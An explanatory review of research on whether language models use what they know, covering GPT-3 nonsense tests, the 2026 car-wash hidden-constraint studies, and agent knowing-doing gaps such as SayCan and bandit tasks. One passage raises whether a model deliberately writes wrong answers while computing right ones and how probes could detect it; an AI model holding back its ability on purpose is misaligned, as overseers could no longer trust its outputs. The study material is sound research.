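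After the LessWrong forum post *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* reported success with the "yo be real" method, Davis (2022) tested the method more fairly. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. So he wrote new questions and allowed a third reply, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. He also published every result from this prompt.

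GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets, an odd but answerable question. It gave no definite answer when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. It correctly answered that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but gave the same answer for 7 April. It gave definite answers to seven questions and got five right. Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance, but unreliably. The prompt had brought out some real ability, though much less than the first demonstrations suggested.

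A fair test of whether a prompt elicits knowledge would therefore choose the prompt's wording using one set of questions and measure its performance on another. It would pair each question with a nearly identical one that has the opposite answer, such as the same question about bleach and about grape juice. It would also repeat each question often enough to average out chance, and report the prompts that failed. For open-ended stories, it would also need continuations written by people and graded in the same way. Marcus and Davis marked GPT-3 down for having a diner borrow a neighbour's spoon, because nobody does that in a restaurant, but their prompt had already made the diner try to drink soup with his eyeglasses.

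Benchmark results give the clearest sign that GPT-3's failures could come from how it was asked. Brown and colleagues had tested the model by comparing the probability it assigned to each answer. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) took questions from some of the same tests, listed the options in the prompt after four solved examples, and asked GPT-3 to choose.

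| Test | Chance | Comparing probabilities (Brown and colleagues) | Choosing from a list (Bian and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 82.8% | 48% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 79.3% | 19% |
| Winograd | 50% | 88.6% | 46% |

GPT-3 did no better than guessing when it had to choose from a list. Bian and colleagues used only 100 questions from each test, but gaps of 35 to 60 points are too large to be explained by the small sample. The answer-only baselines suggest that some of the higher scores came from clues in the answers. Even so, a person who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that GPT-3 had no common sense.

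### Writing what a foolish author would write

One way to tell a weak model from a badly chosen prompt is to consider whether a perfect predictor of human writing would fail in the same way. If it would, the problem is the task, because the user asked for a likely continuation but wanted something else, such as the truth. Otherwise, the model lacks ability, and a larger or better-trained one may not fail.

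GPT-3's trouble with adding long numbers is of the first type, since people who write out sums usually get them right. The juice story may well be of the second. Writers seldom mention that a character sniffed a drink and could not smell it unless something is wrong with the drink, so a perfect predictor might also have the character die. At temperature 0, GPT-3 added a moral to one version, advising readers to make sure they know what they are drinking. It was writing a cautionary tale, which requires the drink to be harmful. Another of Marcus and Davis's prompts describes a lawyer with stained trousers and a very stylish bathing suit. That situation belongs in a comedy, and GPT-3 sent him to court in the bathing suit. Genre is a much weaker explanation for the baker who digs through detergent.

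On this view, designing a prompt means writing an opening that people would probably continue with the text the user wants. This is a small case of the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to do what people want, and better prediction does not always make it easier. If someone writes "Here is how to build a cheap fusion reactor", the author is most likely a crank, and a better predictor will imitate the crank more faithfully. Some people objected at the time that OpenAI had merely chosen to offer GPT-3 as a text completer, and that training it on examples of good answers would remove most of the difficulty. Such training did make it much easier to get good answers from later versions.

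When GPT-3 imitates a character who makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the model could have answered correctly. In one story from 2020, a character called Holo is asked for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1. She answers 19, then sees that the correct answer is 20 and laments that she has lost again. GPT-3 wrote both numbers. It may have worked out the sum and then given Holo a mistake to suit her character, or it may have got the sum slightly wrong at first and then produced the right number by luck. After a character named John failed to balance a set of brackets in another story, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, offered OpenAI a bounty for finding out whether GPT-3 could have done better than John did.

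Many who replied thought it obvious that a text predictor would write stupid lines for a stupid character. They also objected to the word "pretending" because it suggests that GPT-3 held back for a purpose of its own, when a wrong answer was just the likely next line. But whether the model computes the right answer while producing the wrong one is a factual question that can't be determined from the text alone.

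GPT-3's internal states might show whether it encoded the fact that grape juice is harmless. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from them. If a probe could tell harmless mixtures from dangerous ones in many other stories, and it classed the grape juice as harmless just before GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead", that would be good evidence that the model encoded the fact but wrote something else. The test would need controls, because a probe can learn a distinction from its own training examples that isn't encoded in the model, and because information can be present in the activations without affecting the output. Outsiders could not run this test on GPT-3 because OpenAI kept its parameters private.

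### Having a fact and picking it out

Bian and colleagues studied the same question through the responses of the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They tested separately whether it could answer a question, identify the knowledge the question required, state that knowledge and use it. They took 20 questions from each of 11 common-sense tests, where possible 10 that ChatGPT had answered correctly and 10 that it had not.

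Researchers first asked ChatGPT what knowledge each question required, and people judged the replies. ChatGPT named 84% of the necessary facts, but only 56% of what it named was necessary. One question was whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or into a trash bag. ChatGPT said this required knowing how to tie a rubber band, which both options involve, but left out that cans are hard and that people like soft pillows.

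Bian and colleagues then asked ChatGPT directly about the things it had named, and 83% of its descriptions were correct. On Social IQa, the test about people's motives and feelings, only 55% were correct, so ChatGPT probably lacked some of the knowledge needed there. The overall figure may overstate ChatGPT's knowledge, because the questions came from its own lists and would tend to leave out facts it had failed to list.

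Finally, Bian and colleagues put the descriptions into the prompt and asked the original questions again. Across the 11 tests, 28 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong, a net gain of 4 in 220. They infer that ChatGPT cannot use what it knows effectively, and suggest that repeating knowledge it already has adds nothing. But about a quarter of the descriptions contained irrelevant or misleading material, and some answers would have changed anyway when the questions were asked again. Explanations written by people helped more. One set corrected 4 of 10 wrong answers and another 8 of 10, although an explanation written to justify the right answer may give it away.

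ChatGPT's results on 11 tests suggest that its wrong answers came more from failing to pick out the necessary knowledge than from getting facts wrong. Its accuracy on a test correlated strongly with how well it picked out that knowledge (0.77), and only weakly with how often its descriptions were correct (0.40). On a test about time, 86% of its descriptions were correct, but it answered only 52% of the questions correctly. With so few tests, these correlations are rough, and the second could be due to chance. But they fit Bar-Hillel's old objection to the advice taker, which was that a machine that has the facts must still find the few that are relevant.

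## Do current models let unstated facts decide their advice?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether he should walk or drive. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, names them as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

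The assistants overlooked a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that rules out an otherwise attractive option. Here the fact is that the car must be at the car wash. The question gives only the short distance, so a model has to supply this fact itself.

### One question and 53 models

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasons. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 models chose "drive", the right answer, on the first try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right sometimes, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. The models chose "drive" in 106 of these 530 tries, or 20%.

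The survey company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the models did better. But more than a quarter of the people answered wrong, and almost all of them must have known that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A wrong answer to this question is therefore weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't know that fact.

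A right answer can also be weak evidence that the unstated fact decided a model's advice. Two of the 11 models that passed the first test, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, argued for driving because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. When Opper repeated the question, Sonar gave the same argument every time but recommended walking. Other models came close to the right reason but still gave the wrong advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

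Later results were only a little better. Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* polled 35 models, of which 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. Yuzhe Tang's *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 brainteasers, includes a group of questions with hidden physical constraints. The models Tang tested got an average of 40% of those right.

### Removing the constraint

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model can answer "drive" for two reasons when a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get their car washed. Its answer may depend on the fact that the car has to be there, or it may favour "drive" whenever someone asks whether to walk or drive. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the errand. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash instead, a model that relies on that fact will answer "walk", while a model with a fixed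 preference will still answer "drive". Scoring only the original question can give full marks to a model with a fixed preference, as can scoring a benchmark without an answer-only baseline.

Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes an unstated constraint. One pair changes "couch" to "lamp", which reverses the better choice because one person can usually carry a lamp down the street but not a couch. Five of 22 trained raters judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and two other people confirmed that the edit changed only the intended fact.

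Each model then answered every question seven times by choosing one of two options. One option, such as driving, respects the constraint, and can be called the cautious option. Let p_A be the share of answers that choose it when the constraint applies, and p_R the share that choose it when the constraint has been removed. The two main scores are

selectivity: S = p_A − p_R

balanced accuracy: ½ × [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

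GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 31% of the time when it did not. Its selectivity, the difference between these two rates, is 0.61, and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.61) / 2, or about 80%. A model that always answers "drive" would score 100% on the ordinary test, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as a coin toss.

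| Model | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 19% | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90% | 25% | 0.653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 24% | 0.637 |
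| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Every model scores higher on the ordinary test than on the paired one, and the ranking changes between them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranks fourth on the paired test because it often chose the cautious option unnecessarily. DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth on the ordinary test to second on the paired one.

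Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The comparison favours the raters, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep, discarding the questions on which people disagreed. The 95% confidence intervals for the top four models include the human figure, so the study does not clearly show that those four differ from people. The gap is much larger for the models at the bottom of the table.

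Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026, and the other studies of hidden constraints described here date from August 2026 or earlier, so none of them covers models released since September. Newer models may also have learned the answer to the car-wash question from the many online discussions of it, which would raise their scores on that question without making them better at noticing hidden constraints in general.

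### Missing a constraint and applying an absent one

The table combines two opposite errors: missing a constraint that applies, such as telling someone to walk to the car wash to wash their car, and applying one that doesn't, such as telling someone to drive there when they only need a gift card. The ordinary test counts only the first error, so it overstates a model's balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates. GPT-5.4 missed constraints in about 8% of its answers and applied absent ones in about 31%, so its ordinary score is about 11 points above its balanced accuracy.

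Li and colleagues sorted the constraints into five types. Averaged over the ten models, the results were:

| Type of constraint | Example | Cautious choice, constraint applies | Cautious choice, constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | A person on foot cannot carry a sofa | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 99.5% | 21.5% |
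| Scope | A petrol station does not repair tyres | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 99.7% | 28.0% |

The models applied constraints of every type that were in fact absent, but most of the constraints they missed were about presence. GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints and none of the others. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, which has to be there for the work, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no presence errors when the constraint applied, so not all current models have this weakness.

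Selectivity gives the two errors equal weight, but one is usually worse for the user. Someone who walks to the car wash has to go back for the car, while someone who drives a lamp across the road only wastes a little petrol. A user might therefore prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek R1, even though R1 is slightly more selective. Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs but never missed a constraint, while R1 usually missed the constraint in three pairs. Unneeded caution matters more as evidence of whether the constraint decided the model's advice. In those 19 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer when the constraint applied, but it usually gave the same answer when the constraint didn't apply.

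The same error can distort grading. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 answers, including 120 to questions from which they had removed the constraint. When the grading instructions named the original constraint, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. When the instructions gave only the question, the correct option and the answer being graded, GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly. A study that uses a language model as its grader could therefore report errors that the tested model never made.

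### How distance competes with the constraint

With seven open models, Li and colleagues could read the probabilities of both answers directly. They changed the distance to the car wash in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. A trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near, was also scored this way. If the need to bring the car decided the model's advice, the car-wash score would stay negative at every distance and hardly change. If the model treated that need as one consideration among several, the car-wash score would rise and fall with the coffee score but stay below it.

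| Model | Coffee at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

In all seven models, the two scores fell together as the distance grew, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and by about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The need to bring the car greatly reduced the odds of walking, but the model still strongly favoured it. It first favoured driving to the car wash at 2 kilometres, where the distance was itself a reason to drive.

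GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but Li and colleagues do not count this as evidence that the constraint decided its answer. The model only slightly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to reverse that preference. Its car-wash score also kept falling with distance, but this is weaker evidence, because a person who knows that the car must be there could still be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 10 metres.

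These scores also depend on how the question is asked. When Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two words, GPT-OSS-120B gave a higher probability to "drive" in all six wordings of the car-wash question. When Opper asked it to choose and give reasons, it said "drive" in one try out of ten. The probability method measures the answer a model would give without writing out any reasoning first, so it may not describe what users see.

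Li and colleagues conclude that the constraint "nudges decisions rather than governing them". The evidence supports this for the seven open models on the car wash question, but the claim understates the effect of constraints on the best models in the 100 pairs. In 88 of those pairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro usually reversed its choice after an edit of at most a few words, which is hard to explain unless the edited fact decided the answer. Even the open models followed some constraints consistently. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service that the user needed, five of the six models tested rejected it at every price.

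The obvious cue does influence models' ordinary written answers. Li and colleagues gave 14 models a larger set of 500 questions, in which 19 scenarios came in three versions, with a strong, medium or weak cue towards the wrong option. For example, the car wash might be 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away. The models' average accuracy was 70% with the strong cue, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

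### Calculating an impossible plan

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this "salience bias", the tendency to work with the details a question states and overlook what the task requires. They wrote 1,145 requests in Chinese, each of which involves an impossible plan and includes, on average, six numbers. In one, a worker must carry 300 kilograms of sand to a building site in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time. The user asks how many trips this will take and what it will cost, but the sand would run out of the bottom of the funnel.

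A correct answer had to identify the impossibility and decline to work out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, at 54.8%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers. These scores don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until strong models failed on them and kept the ones that caused failures.

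Many of the wrong answers mentioned the problem at the start. GLM-5.1 identified the impossibility early and declined in 27.1% of cases, but in another 44.0% it identified it early and did the calculation anyway. It therefore went ahead in about 62% of the cases where it identified the problem early. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 20%. Wu and colleagues report 86.2% for GLM-5.1, but their calculation leaves out all the cases in which the model identified the problem and declined.

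An answer that warns the user and then goes ahead anyway is not always bad advice. An answer that says the funnel will leak, and then adds that 300 kilograms in loads of 8 would take 38 trips, would count as a failure under the grading rules. But this failure is milder than telling someone to walk to the car wash, because the user would have learned that the plan does not work.

### Why prompt fixes can mislead

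Jo looked for a prompt that would make Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the car-wash question correctly, with the distance changed to 100 metres, and tried each prompt 20 times. The most effective addition was STAR, a job-interview format in which the speaker describes the situation, task, action and result.

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
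| Role and facts about the user and her car | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, facts and further background | 20 of 20 |

The facts included that the user was at home and her car was in the driveway. Claude recommended walking in 14 of 20 tries, so having the relevant facts in the prompt did not ensure that it used them. STAR added no facts, but it made the model write down the goal before giving advice. The goal it wrote was to get the car to the car wash in all 17 correct answers, and to get the person there in the three wrong ones.

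The benefit did not carry over to a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 tries with the short STAR prompt. Jo then used the prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, which contained the same STAR instructions among more than 60 lines of other directions. Claude was right in 0 of 20 tries with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. In a separate trial, it began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the STAR steps, and ended by telling the user to drive.

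Jo suggests that instructions such as "Lead with specifics" made the model commit to an answer before it had reasoned. That fits the last example, but Jo did not test it by changing only the order of the instructions. The second study also had no trials with the question alone, so it cannot show how much of the perfect score came from STAR rather than the newer model.

Neither study included a version without the constraint, such as the gift-card errand. A prompt can raise the score on the usual question just by making a model more cautious. Suppose a model chooses the cautious option 70% of the time when a constraint applies and 20% of the time when it does not, and a new prompt raises these figures to 90% and 40%. Accuracy on the usual questions rises by 20 points, but selectivity stays at 0.50, so the model is no better at telling when the constraint applies.

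Li and colleagues therefore tested three prompts on both versions of their 100 pairs, with four models. One told the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one, much like STAR, to break the goal into steps or resources. Among the 12 combinations of prompt and model, the only statistically reliable improvement was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break down the goal. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. It lowered DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, almost entirely by making the model apply constraints that were absent. Accuracy barely changed when the constraint applied, so an ordinary test containing only those cases would have missed the drop.

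On the larger set of 500 questions, listing the conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten tries from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 pairs, the same prompt lowered GPT-5.4's selectivity by 0.04. General caution cannot fully explain these results, since GPT-5.4 improved on the larger set both with and without the constraint. The two sets differ in format, grading and how closely the paired versions match, and Li and colleagues could not say which difference was responsible. Llama 4 Scout's overall score on the larger set rose by 6.6 points, which masked a fall from 66.9% to 57.0% on the questions with a hidden constraint.

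*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) describes a similar side effect. Its interventions made models mention the prerequisite more often, so they gave more right answers when the constraint applied but were also needlessly cautious more often when it did not.

Wu and colleagues report larger gains. Telling models to check first whether the tools and conditions could do the job raised the share of correct answers from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But every request in their set is impossible, so a model that called every plan impossible would get a perfect score. The gains may be real, but showing that would require adding matching requests with workable plans, such as carrying the sand in a bucket.

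Stating the constraint worked better. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of the same length, about the colour of the couch, made no difference. But stating the constraint helps only users who have already noticed it.

### Do the models know where the car must be?

If a model gives the wrong advice but answers correctly when asked where the car must be, it has the fact and did not act on it. Opper, Jo, and Li and colleagues did not ask that question directly. The nearest test is a follow-up question that Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 after each wrong answer: "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" When the original prompt contained only the car-wash question, Claude corrected itself in 19 of 20 tries. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up is leading. It implies that walking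 is a problem, so a model that reversed its advice whenever a user challenged it would also have passed.

Wu and colleagues then removed the story and the numbers from their impossible plans and asked four models directly whether the central claim was feasible. Between 90% and 97% of the answers were now correct. However, they did this only for cases in which the model had pointed out the problem in its first answer and gone ahead anyway. The result confirms that the models had the knowledge in those cases, but it doesn't show whether they had it when they failed to mention the problem. None of the claims were feasible, so a model that always answered "no" would have been correct every time.

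Some of the wrong answers to the car-wash question are better evidence that the model had the missing fact, because they state it. Jo estimates that in about 10% of the failures in the first study, Claude acknowledged without a leading question that the car had to be at the car wash, and still recommended walking. In the other 90%, the model plausibly had the fact too, since it readily corrected itself, but we can't tell from its advice alone.

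*BrainBench* attributes such errors to a failure to activate knowledge in context. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* claims more specifically that the model represents the constraint internally but does not use it in the decision. One of its criteria is whether a probe can read from the model's activations that the constraint applies. A simpler behavioural test would be to ask a model where the car must be and what a person needs to bring to buy a gift card, then request advice on both errands in separate conversations. If the model answered both direct questions correctly but gave wrong advice, that would be a clear case of it having knowledge and not using it.

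## Do agents act on what they state correctly?

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions and sees the results, such as a program that controls a robot or orders stock for a shop. Seeing the results can expose a mistake, as when an agent walks to a car wash and finds that it has left the car behind. But the agent has to use what it knows to choose an action at every step, and it may fail to do so. Researchers call it the knowing-doing gap when an agent states the right action, or the facts that determine it, and then does something else.

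### Plans that sounded right but would not run

GPT-3's early plans for household tasks often failed simply because GPT-3 wasn't given a list of the available actions. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 planned 88 tasks, such as getting a glass of milk, after being shown one worked example. The plans were for VirtualHome, a simulated home whose characters can perform 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening things. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task and approved 77.9% of the plans on average, but only 7.8% would run in VirtualHome.

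The judges approved only 70.1% of the plans that people had written for the same tasks. But those people had to use VirtualHome's limited set of actions, while GPT-3 could write anything, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3 is the better planner.

Some plans would not run because they skipped a common-sense step, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk. Others used words that VirtualHome could not interpret, such as "open TV" instead of "switch on TV". The 7.8% figure reflects both kinds of failure, so it is a poor measure of how much common sense GPT-3 had. GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor, scored 39.4%, mostly because it copied the worked example, which was certain to run, regardless of the task.

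Huang and colleagues then used a second language model to replace each step with whichever of 47,522 permitted steps was closest in meaning. They added the replacement to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next step, and chose a worked example of a similar task. With these changes, 73.1% of the plans would run, but the judges approved only 66.1%, partly because some steps had no close equivalent. GPT-3 still had no information about the room, such as whether the fridge was already open.

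Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, supplied that information to a Google robot in an office kitchen. Their system, SayCan, starts from a list of skills that the robot has learned, such as "pick up the sponge". A language model called PaLM estimates how likely each skill is to be the right next step. A second program, trained on the robot's past successes and failures, estimates from the camera image how likely the robot is to succeed at the skill now. SayCan multiplies the two:

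score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction and steps so far) × P(robot succeeds | current state)

The robot performs the skill with the highest score, and the process repeats until "done" scores highest. Suppose a user says, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model on its own might suggest a vacuum cleaner, but SayCan cannot choose one because it is not among the robot's skills. With invented probabilities, the first two choices might look like this:

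| Situation | Skill | Useful | Possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sponge in view | Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| No sponge in view | Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Sponge in front of the robot | Find a sponge | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Sponge in front of the robot | Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

At first PaLM ranks picking up the sponge highest, but the robot cannot do that yet, so it looks for a sponge. Once it finds one, it picks it up and brings it to the user.

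In a replica of the kitchen, SayCan chose a correct plan for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot carried out 74%. Without the estimate of what was possible, only 67% of the plans were correct. The estimate helped most with 11 instructions that the robot received partway through a task, for example when it might already be holding the can it was supposed to put down. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the estimate and two without it. The robot completed none of the 101 instructions when Ahn and colleagues bypassed the language model and gave them directly to the program that controls the robot's movements.

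Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the remaining errors to the language model, which often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. Multiplying by the chance of success doesn't correct a wrong estimate of which action is useful. It would not fix the car-wash answer either, since walking to a car wash is possible.

### Working out the right button and pressing another

A language model can also fail to act on a conclusion it has just written down. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a task that resembles a row of slot machines. The agent has 50 presses to earn as much reward as possible from several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent does not know, so the agent has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might give more.

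A standard algorithm for this problem, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each button a score that is higher if the button has paid well or if the agent has seldom pressed it. In examples that Schmied and colleagues wrote for training, the score is

U = average payout + √(1 / number of presses)

An untried button has an infinite score, so the algorithm tries every button once before it repeats any. In one example, the agent has pressed blue, green and red once each and received −1.91, 1.41 and 0.45. The buttons' scores are now −0.91, 2.41 and 1.45. Yellow and orange are still untried, so the algorithm presses yellow, whereas a greedy agent would press green again.

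Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them in 64 games of 50 presses each. To measure "knowing", they compared the model's scores with the true ones and counted its reasoning as correct if the same button scored highest in both, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They measured "doing" by the button it pressed. A press was optimal if that button had the highest score of all, and greedy if it had the highest score only among the buttons already tried.

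Gemma reasoned correctly 87% of the time, but in those cases it made the greedy choice 58% of the time and the optimal choice only 21%. The paper also reports 89% for correct reasoning in one place and 64% for greedy choices in another, but greedy choices outnumber optimal ones by well over two to one either way.

In these numbers, a greedy press counts as a mistake only while some button is untried, because once the agent has tried every button, the greedy choice is also the optimal one. An agent that avoids one button for 40 presses can make the same mistake 40 times. The test therefore shows that Gemma is persistently reluctant to try new buttons, even when it calculates that it should, but not that it departs from its reasoning in most kinds of decision.

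Models were also reluctant to try new buttons when they did not have to calculate UCB scores. In games with ten buttons, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 tried about 65% of the buttons in 50 presses, and the 2-billion-parameter version tried 40%. When the buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the largest version tried almost 90%. The labels do not affect the right strategy, so part of the problem was how the task was presented, as it often was with GPT-3.

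The smallest version also tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the record of earlier presses, even if that button gave low rewards. When one button dominated the record, the smallest version pressed it 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest version. Schmied and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from learning to predict text, where continuing a repeated pattern is often correct.

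The researchers therefore tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it makes rewarded choices more often. The two smaller versions of Gemma wrote out their reasoning, pressed a button and received its payout as a reward. After 30,000 updates, the earnings of both were closer to what they would have earned by always pressing the best button. The share of buttons that the smallest version tried rose by 12 percentage points. In records with at most ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Adding a reward of one point for each new button increased the share of buttons tried by more, from 50% to 70%.

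Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap. But they report comparing knowing with doing in the largest version, and these training results are for the smaller ones. The trained models played better, and it's reasonable to infer that a gap caused by too little exploration would shrink too, but this still needs a direct test.

### Seeing the problem but paying too much

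In the button task, the agent sees every payout that the algorithm sees. A shop manager has a harder job because falling sales may have several causes, none of them labelled. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) argues that earlier studies cannot separate errors of inference from errors of action in tasks like the manager's. Some use single decisions whose right answer is easy to calculate. Others compare the agent with a program that can see hidden information, so a poor result may mean that the agent did not know about a problem, or that it knew and responded badly. The objection about hidden information does not apply to the button task, but we learn little from that task about agents that have to infer what is going on.

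In STOCKTAKE, the agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six conditions can change without notice: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, congestion at the port, product quality and access to the Suez Canal. The agent sees only signs of these conditions, such as how long ships are waiting to unload. Each week, it must write down what it thinks is happening before ordering. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 a unit and takes one week. Each missed sale costs $20.

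Deb and Krishnan compare the agent with a program that receives the same weekly reports and nothing about the hidden conditions. For each condition, the program keeps a probability for every possible state and updates it each week:

new P(state) ∝ P(this week's sign | state) × Σ P(state | earlier state) × old P(earlier state)

Suppose the program starts with a 10% probability that the port is congested, and the observed wait is nine times as likely at a congested port as at a clear one. The probability of congestion rises to (0.1 × 9) / (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1), or 50%. The program then simulates about 200 possible futures, estimates the cost of several actions in each, and chooses the cheapest action.

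A second program ignores the signs and simply orders enough each week to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to about 93 units. Each agent's skill score places its total cost between those of the two programs:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of informed program)

In one scenario, costs were $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the informed program and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Claude's skill was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932), or 0.26, so it saved about a quarter as much as the informed program. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore the signs.

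Four models each ran once in 50 scenarios. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, read their weekly explanations and recorded which problems they named.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Average skill | Scenarios in which it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

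The models were about equally good at naming problems, usually in the week the problems began, but they differed widely in how well they limited the cost. On average, Grok and DeepSeek did worse at this than a rule that ignored every sign of a problem, even though they named the problems they detected slightly sooner than the other two models did. Some very costly runs pulled down DeepSeek's average. Its median skill was 0.15, and it beat the rule more often than not.

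One of those costly runs began with a two-week canal closure. DeepSeek identified the closure, then locked in its freight rate for four weeks and paid for air freight. It also ordered 80 more units, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week. The canal soon reopened, but the fees and storage costs continued, and DeepSeek's skill in that scenario was −1.45.

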